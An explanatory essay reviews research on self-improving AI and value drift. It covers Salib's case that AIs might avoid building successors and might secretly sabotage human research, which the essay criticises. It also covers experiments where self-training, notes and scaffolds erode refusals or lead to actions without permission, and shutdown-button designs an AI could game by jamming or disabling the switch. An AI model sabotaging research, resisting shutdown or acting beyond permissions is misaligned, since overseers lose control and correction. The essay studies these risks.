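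Testing loses much of what a proof provides, though. The successor described earlier plays perfectly except that it resigns against one opening, which comes up once in a thousand games. A tester who plays a thousand games has a 37% chance of never meeting that opening. A proof that the successor plays well against every opening would have to cover it.

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a successor violates its goal in fewer than one task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent tasks with no violation. Testing a hundred successors this way would take three million tasks. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later and the system behaves the same way when tested.

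Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give an example of how test conditions can mislead. A search program was set the task of designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working aren't enough, and people also need to understand why it should work.

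A theory of how one agent can trust another may be useful even if it can't run on a real machine. Nobody can search the full tree of possible chess games, but programmers needed the idea of that tree before they could explain why a practical shortcut worked. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked that idea, argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. On this view, Löb's theorem matters more as a sign that researchers don't yet understand what justifies one agent in trusting another than as an obstacle that an actual AI will run into.

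The score may also be wrong. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) analyses self-improvement procedures under an ideal score function and notes that practical score functions may be biased, noisy or inconsistent. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to accept changes rose while externally measured correctness fell.

Roesner and Kohno ran an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can modify its own improvement procedure. Some of the programming tasks in its benchmark involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check, and the benchmark rewarded this. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

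If a system can also change its tests, a higher score may mean only that the tests have changed. Pu and colleagues warn that a revised improvement process can invalidate earlier checks, because those checks applied to a system that improved itself differently. A proof-based agent has a similar problem when it replaces its own proof search, but it would detect that it had no proof, whereas a test-based system would still get a score, which may be high.

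### An AI that is afraid of its successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would probably decline to build a more capable successor if it knew it couldn't check whether the successor would share its goals. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the standard reasons why people should fear advanced AI and applies them to the AI itself. These reasons are that a highly capable system can have any goal, that it will find power and resources useful for almost any goal, and that nobody knows how to give it the right one.

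Salib thinks an AI usually can't solve this problem by copying its own goal into the successor. Suppose training rewarded a system for each paperclip it made. If the system gives its successor the same rule, the successor gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, so the two compete for steel.

The AI could instead connect both systems to the same score. But a system may learn a goal that differs from what its training rewarded. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned a reward. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys anyway. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might learn to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would then score higher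 even though, by the first system's values, it wastes metal.

To pass on its real values, an AI would have to find them among its billions of weights, which is as hard for it as for its developers. Making an exact copy avoids retraining, but a copy that wants to maximise its own output still competes with the original. Moving to faster hardware is safer, although Salib thinks even a much faster version of the same mind might develop different priorities.

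Whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on whether it can do so, recognise the risk, and align the improved system with its own goals. Salib considers every order in which these three capabilities could develop.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops to solve alignment | Moderate |
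| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

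He expects the easiest capability to arrive first, which makes the third row the most likely. Before an AI can deliberately improve itself, it has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. It also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because only some of the ways to build a capable system are safe. Human abilities are some evidence for this ranking. Most people can follow a film about dangerous machines, a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

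The dangerous rows look less alarming because the conditions that would make them likely would probably also let people solve alignment soon. AIs would usually solve alignment before they could improve themselves only if alignment were easier than improving AI, and people can already improve AI.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." That would give people time to solve alignment first. He credits Joshua Gans with reaching a similar conclusion earlier, using an economic model with stronger assumptions. One was that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power.

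### Would they hold back together?

An AI that chooses not to improve itself doesn't stop others from doing so. People who think advanced AI is dangerous build it anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first only a handful of systems might be capable of self-improvement. He also suggests that the situation may be more like a stag hunt, where holding back is best for everyone as long as everyone else does, than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

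Salib notes that showing code would help only if the other AI could understand it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because if an AI can't find its own goals in its weights, it is unlikely to find another AI's.

The cooperating AIs would also have to deal with human researchers, who would keep building new systems. Salib suggests that the AIs might corrupt the researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. But AIs that secretly sabotage research would already be out of human control, and their sabotage could also wreck the alignment research that people would need the extra time to do.

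The argument against building a successor also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't build one. Suppose the AI values the outcome at 10 if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and 0 if it builds one that doesn't. It should build the successor if it is more than 10% confident that the goals will match. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals. Staying as it is becomes worth only 5, and the confidence it needs falls to 5%. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for an AI to risk building its own successor.

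An AI could also improve itself with little risk to its goals by writing better notes, building tools or revising its scaffold, all without retraining its weights. An AI whose goals concern the state of the world, and not its own output, would not object to a more capable successor that shared them. Salib expects AIs to have goals about their own output by default, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. That is plausible for a paperclip machine, but less obviously true of a language model that learned from text about other people's aims.

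The most serious difficulty for Salib's argument is that developers decide on most improvements. Salib acknowledges that people could build superhuman AI directly, and that they might improve AI using narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals. He excludes those systems from his argument because they aren't rational actors pursuing their goals. Yet AI now contributes to its own improvement largely as an assistant to researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in late 2026, mostly because of AI. That doesn't look much like a plateau, although Salib could reply that the models hadn't yet reached the level he had in mind or had no say in their own improvement.

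In 2024, Salib observed that GPT-4 could explain the risk one AI poses to another but didn't seem very good at machine learning research. Later models are much better at it. If they can also explain the risk, they have two of his three capabilities, in roughly the order he expected, and they still help train their replacements. A model may be able to explain a risk to an AI's goals without having goals of its own that it acts to protect. And if a model did become reluctant to help, its developers could train it to be more helpful or give the work to another model.

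## What happens to the values of language models that improve themselves?

Language models that train on their own output often become more willing to help with harmful requests, even when that isn't a goal of the training. The theorems about rational agents concern ideal systems that choose their own successors. In the experiments so far, researchers instead set up a loop in which a model's own answers, notes or code edits affect what it does later, then measured how often the model refused harmful requests or acted without permission.

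### A model that teaches itself

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. In self-distillation, the two are the same model, but the teacher also reads some extra text. If that text is good advice about writing proofs, the student learns to write proofs as though it had read the advice. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round, and the process needs no human supervision.

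Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher a cue with no useful content, the single word "Excellent". One round of their main method works like this:

1. The teacher reads a request together with the cue and writes an answer.
2. The student reads the request without the cue. At each point in the teacher's answer, the training procedure compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token.
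3. The procedure adjusts the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's.
4. The adjusted model serves as both teacher and student for the next request.

If T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w at some point in the answer, and S(w) is the student's, the loss at that point is

loss = Σ_w T(w) · ln(T(w) / S(w))

and the procedure adds this up over the whole answer. The loss is zero if the cue makes no difference. This method is called off-policy because the student learns from answers it didn't write. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies the probabilities.

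The training set was 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, and used a separate language model to judge whether each answer complied. Phi-4 14B, which has 14 billion weights, complied with 26% of these requests before training and 94% after four passes through the training set, or 80 small updates. Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to 97% after six passes.

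| Off-policy training | Phi-4 14B, from 26% | Qwen3 14B, from 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful requests, cue "Excellent" | 94% | 97% |
| 20 harmful requests, cue "Do not help with my request" | Similar or lower | Similar or lower |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless requests, cue "Excellent" | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless requests chosen by a search, cue "Excellent" | 70% | 83% |

An irrelevant cue, "I like Owls", had nearly as strong an effect as "Excellent", raising Phi-4 to 89%. The on-policy version had a weaker effect, but "Excellent" still brought the two models to between 47% and 57%. The control cue, "Do not help with my request", shows that whether the loop weakens refusals depends on what the teacher reads.

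The drift also depends on the teacher changing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening its answer with agreement, which is odds of 1 to 99, and the cue raises those odds by 10%. If each round completely closes the gap between student and teacher, the odds after n rounds are

1.1ⁿ × 1/99

The chance of agreement reaches 50% after about 48 rounds and 95% after 80. If the teacher remains the original model, the student's chance reaches the teacher's 1.1% in one round and stays there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran this comparison and found that compliance didn't rise when the teacher stayed fixed. It fell slightly when they simply trained the models on the same 20 safe answers.

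They suspect a mechanism of this kind. The trained models differed from the originals mostly in the first few tokens of each answer, where earlier research found that safety training has most of its effect. But my small calculation requires a cue that favours agreement from the start, and the actual cues initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it. Nobody has yet explained why the loop moves towards compliance.

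### How much harm does the loop need?

Models trained only on randomly generated harmless requests, such as asking how many days a leap year has, didn't show the drift. The researchers could still cause it by selecting particular harmless requests. They scored each request by how far one update on it would shift the model from refusing towards complying, then trained the model on the highest scorers. To calculate the scores, they needed compliant answers from a model that had already drifted. The result therefore shows that dangerous sets of harmless-looking requests exist, but gives little evidence of how often a developer would assemble one by accident.

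The models trained on selected harmless requests also gave less harmful answers than their compliance rates suggest. A second test, StrongREJECT, rates how harmful an answer is from 0 to 1. After off-policy training, Qwen3 complied with 83% of the requests on SORRY-Bench, but its average StrongREJECT score rose only from about 0.11 to 0.24.

In a more realistic version, another language model played a user who gave feedback and was told to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the on-policy runs, the simulated user praised whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they appeared. That makes the later drift less surprising, but not the beginning, when the user was praising only refusals.

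Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models drifted further. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, became slightly safer, while the largest, with 32 billion, gained 64 percentage points of compliance. Small models had less room to rise because they began with higher compliance, but larger models also respond more strongly to extra text in their prompts, which gives the student a stronger signal to copy. Frontier models are much larger still, and results from one model family are a weak basis for predicting how they would behave.

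The headline figures come from the worst stage of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded versions that produced too much garbled text, then picked the stage that scored highest for harmfulness on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped training earlier might get less drift, but might also fail to notice it, because the drifted models did as well as before at school mathematics and at following instructions.

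### Learning from harmless experience

Other kinds of self-training have also weakened refusals. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) measures how refusal rates change when models improve their abilities without a safeguard. Models from three families initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests, lost 15–20 percentage points within 200 steps, and ended at around 70–75%. Most of the loss came early, whereas a constant risk at every step would have produced a steadier decline, so the calculation about a hundred modifications at 99% is a poor guide here. The paper predicts that longer runs would lose more, but its own curves had levelled off.

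Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of self-improvement. In one, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every version scored worse on safety afterwards, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they checked two models every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually throughout. Some of these systems started from base models, which have had only pretraining, so they may have had little trained caution to lose.

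An agent can drift in the same direction with its weights fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful programming requests:

| | Without its notes | With its notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |
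| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

In a quarter of cases the agent no longer refused but also didn't produce working harmful code. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the rise in harm, though the agent carried out over thirty times as many harmful requests as before.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its notes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings. Given these records, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, at the expense of the user or the business. None of them did so without the records. Shao and colleagues wrote a tempting shortcut into the records, so the cases show that the weakness exists but not how often it would arise in ordinary work.

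In a simulation that let the record build up by itself, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. After a refund to an unreasonable customer earned it a high rating, it suddenly began offering refunds much too freely. This result comes from one simulation with ten test questions at each check, but a single misleading success can clearly do a lot of damage if an agent treats its notes as rules.

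Notes about refusing can help, but they can also make an agent too cautious. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps on websites and in simulated physical settings. Experience of harmless tasks made them less safe. Experience of refusing made them safer but also led them to refuse legitimate requests. Similarly, the care-home AI might learn to protect residents' medical records and then refuse to show them to the nurses.

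### Changing the program around the model

A scaffold can change how a system behaves even if the model inside it hasn't changed. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work, to improve performance on coding tests. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement asked the model for three answers and combined them into one. The system's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

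The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and a refusal has few details. If the three answers were independent and the system refused only when all of them did, a refusal rate of 36.3% for each would give

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Three answers from one model to the same request are rarely independent, so this shouldn't be taken as a full explanation. But it shows how a system could nearly stop refusing while the model itself was as inclined to refuse as ever.

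In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that must check for permission before acting. A language model repeatedly rewrote each program to make it cheaper to run, while the model's own weights stayed fixed.

The care-home AI could have the same problem. Suppose it sends photographs to a resident's family and checks that she still agrees before sending each one. To save time, it rewrites itself to remember her answer and check again only when her consent form changes. The new version passes every test. The home then lets residents put a relative in charge of their consent. When a resident's daughter withdraws permission, the form on file doesn't change, so the AI keeps sending photographs.

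Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four generations of rewriting. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 took actions without permission, although they had passed all the earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to do permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did the original programs, which checked permission every time. The improved programs had become more efficient by relying on an assumption that later turned out to be false.

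In 48 further runs, Zhang and colleagues built their tests into existing self-improvement software, including parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of these runs, the system was still choosing an unsafe program after 100 rounds of editing, even though its archive contained a correct one. The system ranked programs by their scores on the old tests, and the unsafe program scored very well on them.

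Failures could also persist when the tests were up to date. One common rule kept the current program unless a replacement beat it, even if the current program and all the proposed replacements failed. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with going back to the original program in 14 cases. Going back restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current program restored it in none. Later versions of self-editing agents can inherit flaws in this way and keep them through many further improvements.

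All this matters to anyone who hopes to keep a system stable by freezing its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that frozen weights guarantee only that improvement will eventually reach a ceiling. Let V be the quality of the system's work, from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V at the start

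A system that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. But the inequality doesn't determine when the gains occur. The system might improve by tiny amounts for 50 rounds, write itself a useful tool, and then improve by 0.3 in one round. An inspector who checked only for changes to the weights would see no reason to test the system again.

The paper only hypothesizes about whether rewriting a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do. It describes an experiment that would test this, but the experiment hasn't been run. In the paper's data on 55 software tasks, Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 over three rounds of revision. This fits the idea of a ceiling, but the unsolved tasks also became fewer and harder, and human programmers' edits shrink over a working session in much the same way. The argument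 is also about ability, not values. The permission experiments are better evidence that behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed, because they measured behaviour directly.

### When safe behaviour lasted or improved

Self-improvement can also make models safer. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) presents FATE, a system that collects an agent's own failures, has it write repairs, and trains it on the repairs that pass a check. Two rounds of this improved the balance of safety and usefulness in several model families, including all six sizes of Qwen3 tested. The Qwen3-8B agent fell for fewer attacks and complied with fewer harmful requests after each round, and it completed more legitimate tasks. As in the experiments where safety declined, the agent learned from its own behaviour, but here the training examples were corrections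 of unsafe behaviour.

Pu and colleagues describe two more systems that improved. ReSI trains several candidate successors and promotes the one with the largest safety gain, provided it still answers harmless requests and follows instructions about as well as the original. Four models went through one to three accepted rounds, and the final tests included kinds of attack the models hadn't seen. In SIGMA, a model writes its own training tasks and marking schemes from a published specification of its intended behavior, then judges its own answers. After one round, it did better on safety tests and kept its general abilities. A model can therefore supply much of its own safety training, although one to three rounds are too few to show what would happen after many more.

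The requirement to keep answering harmless requests matters because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones. FATE and the experiments by Zhang and colleagues also measured whether systems still did their intended work.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) tries to make a model's behaviour agree with its own account of how it behaves. Training on the explanations raised their accuracy about when the model should refuse from 36% to 92%, and the model still refused 3% of ordinary requests. Training only the behaviour increased refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%. General knowledge changed little in either case. A model that describes its limits accurately is easier to supervise, but it doesn't necessarily have good values. A model could also become consistent by changing its explanation to fit bad behaviour.

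In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the unsafe programs were easy to replace. When the system ran the current tests on its whole archive instead of relying on old scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the main tests. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 when the system kept the old scores. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. In tests on the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of edits to the current version, compared with only one after edits to the original.

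In the main experiment, systems that fully tested every change from the start, or could return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, had correct programs after 12 generations. On average, these programs still cut the cost of running the service by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests, so safety didn't require giving up the improvements. Some of the other systems also ended safely but had acted without permission along the way. Correcting the program later doesn't undo the harm from those actions, such as sending out a resident's photographs.

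Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, report that constraints largely held over as many as 20 cycles. Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering:

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Violations of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 170 |

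More than half of the violations were fabricated claims, and over a quarter were overconfidence. The constraints that held perfectly were ones a program can check, such as whether code is valid. Truthfulness, which is closer to what people mean by a value, was harder to preserve.

The study is weaker evidence than its 20 cycles suggest. Each task had its own series of cycles, so the process looks more like revising an answer than making a lasting change to the model. Sahoo and colleagues give contradictory figures for the share of tasks that settled down before the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. They emphasise that their "Goal Drift Index" stayed below a danger threshold of 0.44, but the system stopped working on a task whenever the index crossed it.

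Across these studies, safe behaviour lasted best where safety was one of the criteria for choosing which examples the model learned from or which changes the system kept. In most of the experiments where safe behaviour declined, task performance was the only criterion. The studies used different systems and tests, so comparing them can't establish the cause. The "Excellent" loop also doesn't fully fit this pattern, since it selected for neither safety nor task performance.

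### Is a change in behaviour a change in goals?

None of these tests measures a model's final goal. SORRY-Bench counts how often a model complies with harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues' tests count the actions a model takes without permission. Pu and colleagues distinguish such limits on behaviour from alignment, which they define as continuing to pursue the goals that people have authorised. They would want evidence about the goals or decision rules behind a change before attributing it to misalignment.

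Suppose the care-home AI used to refuse to tell visitors which medicines residents were taking, and after a year of self-improvement it tells anyone who asks. Its final goal might have changed, but there are other possibilities:

| What may have changed | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The way it begins an answer | In a separate conversation, it still says that the information is private |
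| What it has learned about the job | It refuses again when staff remove its notes about which answers got high ratings |
| Its scaffold | Most of its draft answers still refuse, but another program picks the ones that don't |
| Its final goal | It still understands the rule and the harm, but ignores residents' privacy in many different situations, even when nothing rewards it for doing so |

Shao and colleagues' experiments with written records fit the second row well, because the models behaved safely without the records. But one could still say that the agent's goal changed if the records count as part of the agent, as they might in a language model. The three-answer arrangement fits the third row. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, what changed was a program that checks permissions, which has no final goal in any interesting sense.

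The self-distillation results are harder to classify. Training on 20 requests affected answers to hundreds of different ones, so the models lost more than a few specific refusals. This could mean a general change in what they were disposed to pursue. But the changes were concentrated at the start of each answer, and a model that starts by agreeing will often continue, so the underlying change may be narrower. Testing whether the drifted models could still identify the harmful requests, as in the paired test for models that overstep their limits, would help but might not settle the question. A model that knew a request was harmful and complied anyway might only have acquired a stronger habit of being helpful.

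The models in these experiments also couldn't choose whether to change. Researchers set up the training loops, and fixed rules determined which program to keep. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, would compare the possible successors by its present goal and might reject the one that complied with everything. The drift therefore doesn't contradict their theorem. It shows that a model's trained behaviour can be fragile when the model can't influence its own training, and developers train nearly all models this way today.

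An AI system's goal can also be wrong or different while its behaviour looks the same. Pu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level of a simple video game, CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully through the level but often went straight past it. During training, going for the coin and going for the end of the level had produced the same moves, so a test that never moved the coin would not have revealed the problem.

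Looking inside a model doesn't settle the question yet either. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the parts of a Llama model that produce refusals during the usual kind of safety training. The overlap between the parts involved at the start and those involved several steps later was about 0.60, which means that two sets of 100 parts would have 75 in common. The parts that produce a refusal can therefore change considerably even during training meant to strengthen refusals, so finding new ones in a self-improved model wouldn't alone show that its goal had changed.

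## How can goals be kept steady or correctable as a system improves?

People may want a system that rewrites itself to keep its goal through every rewrite, but also to let them change the goal if they got it wrong. These aims conflict. If the care-home AI never lets its goal change, it will keep hanging posters of smiling faces whatever anyone tells it. But if it accepts every change requested, anyone who gets hold of the staff password can give it a different goal.

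### Storing a goal for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular person. It claims only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to create one.

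Storing a goal is the easy part of keeping it steady, because error correction and copies in distant places can protect it almost perfectly. Repeating each step of a calculation protects the calculation in the same way. The number of repeats needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

The institution could also store an AI that had spent years learning what the founders meant, and start it up whenever a new question arose. This could preserve much more than a text does. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a technology they had never heard of.

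Perfect storage still doesn't prevent drift, because a useful system has to keep learning, and learning can shift any goals that aren't stored separately from its other knowledge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Reset working systems often to a version that has passed thorough tests.
- Have copies with less experience supervise any system that needs long experience to do its job.
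- Put important decisions to several fresh copies of the original, and give each copy the facts in a different order. If their answers depend on the order, something irrelevant is affecting their judgment.

Suppose after ten years the care-home AI stops telling families about minor falls, and a fresh copy of the original reads a summary of this and objects. The AI's values may have drifted, or the summary might have left out that the residents had asked for more privacy. A short summary can easily make a good decision sound bad, so someone has to define what a fair summary includes.

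A very cautious institution could go further by keeping its systems away from any argument that made them disagree, giving up philosophy, or halting technological change altogether. These measures would keep the institution's values from being corrupted, but also from improving. Finnveden and colleagues count locking in bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. Values could be bad without being cruel if they overlooked something worth having and were too inflexible for anyone to correct later.

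Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be better for an institution to resist every change except those made through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. In one of their designs that would suit this, a central source interprets the goal and every other system has to intend only what that source wants, so a system in an unfamiliar situation has a reason to consult it. In a care home, for example, if the residents and staff were the source, they could correct a mistake once and every system in the home would follow. But whoever captured the source would also control everything, so Finnveden and colleagues consider having several sources that settle their disagreements before guiding the other systems.

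### What it means to be correctable

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
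- preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The last condition means that a corrigible system may create only corrigible successors.

Soares and colleagues want a system that has no incentive to resist correction. They reject the approach of keeping the system's goal and adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. They argue that the system would still gain by deceiving people, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the penalty's wording had missed. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Value learning doesn't guarantee that a system will accept correction either, since a system can be unsure what satisfies people and still refuse to let them correct how it finds out.

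### Making an AI indifferent to its off switch

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

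Suppose the care-home AI has a shutdown button. A normal day's work is worth 100 points, and there is a 30% chance that the staff will press the button. The AI could jam the button, which cuts the chance to 1%, or alarm the staff, which raises it to 90%. Either distraction lowers the value of the day's work to 95 points. The AI's choice depends on how many points its designers give it for shutting down when someone presses the button. If they give it 10, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 points.

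| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Alarm the staff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 94 | 19 | Jam the button |
| 300 | 160 | 97 | 280 | Alarm the staff |
| Adjusted to match the day's work | 100 | 95 | 95 | Leave it alone |

No fixed number of points would keep the AI in balance for long, because the value of carrying on changes. An AI that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown. The version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analyse therefore recalculates the points for each action a:

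U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

U_N scores normal work and U_S scores shutting down properly. Once somebody presses the shutdown button, the AI gets U_S plus an adjustment f, which is the U_N score it would have expected from carrying on minus the U_S score it expects. If the AI expects 100 from normal work, and U_S is 10 for shutting down and 0 for continuing, then f is 100 - 10 = 90 when the AI leaves the button alone. After a press, the AI gets 10 + 90 = 100 if it shuts down and 0 + 90 = 90 if it doesn't, so it shuts down. Before that, it expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even one point to influence whether the staff press it.

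### Why the indifference doesn't reach successors

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists several goals for such a design, including one that the formula does not meet: the AI should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

Suppose the AI is writing software for a motorised medicine trolley. Making the trolley respond to the shutdown button takes a little longer and lowers the value of the day's work to 99. If the trolley doesn't respond to the button, it will keep rolling down the corridor after everything else has stopped, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S.

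| | Trolley obeys the button | Trolley ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | 10 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The adjustment raises the AI's utility by exactly as much as the runaway trolley's harm lowers it, so the AI builds the trolley that ignores the button because that takes less effort. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little effort is saved and however bad the failed shutdown would be. The same calculation applies when the AI rewrites its own code and could save a little memory by removing the shutdown routine. They suspect that the requirements conflict. An AI that acts exactly as a maximiser of U_N would until somebody presses the button will not use any resources to prepare for that moment.

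Carey finds a related fault in a simpler version, in which the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects once it has reached the point where someone presses the button. The AI may still avoid reaching that point, or turn itself into an agent that has no button.

The formula also rewards a kind of self-deception. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The AI could instead build a small arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10, even though the plan doesn't affect the coin. An AI that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

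### What later designs change

*Human Control* (2023) describes causal indifference, which scores each plan by adding two imagined cases:

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

Here "do" means we imagine someone setting the button by hand, regardless of what would otherwise have determined its position. The trolley that obeys now scores 99 + 10 = 109, and the one that ignores the button scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the AI builds the one that obeys. The arm also becomes useless, because setting the button by hand doesn't affect the coin. The guarantee holds only if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, shutting down is safe, and people remain vigilant enough to ask for it when they should.

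*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes how an agent's tendency to protect its goal can help keep the agent correctable. The agent's reward function includes its shutdown behaviour, so when it protects that function, it also passes the behaviour on to its successors. This relies on the agent's ordinary goal not giving it a separate reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

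More recent proposals change the agent's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had pointed out the danger that such an AI might threaten people or cause trouble until they shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

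Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on work by Elliott Thornley, trained agents to have preferences only between courses of events of equal length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that the agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The training rewarded them for choosing at random among the possible lengths and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

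*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that being neutral about game length wastes opportunities. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets ten, while a neutral agent averages 5.5 because it chooses each length half the time. Agents in these games can't rewrite themselves or build other agents, so their success is no evidence that a neutral agent would build neutral successors.

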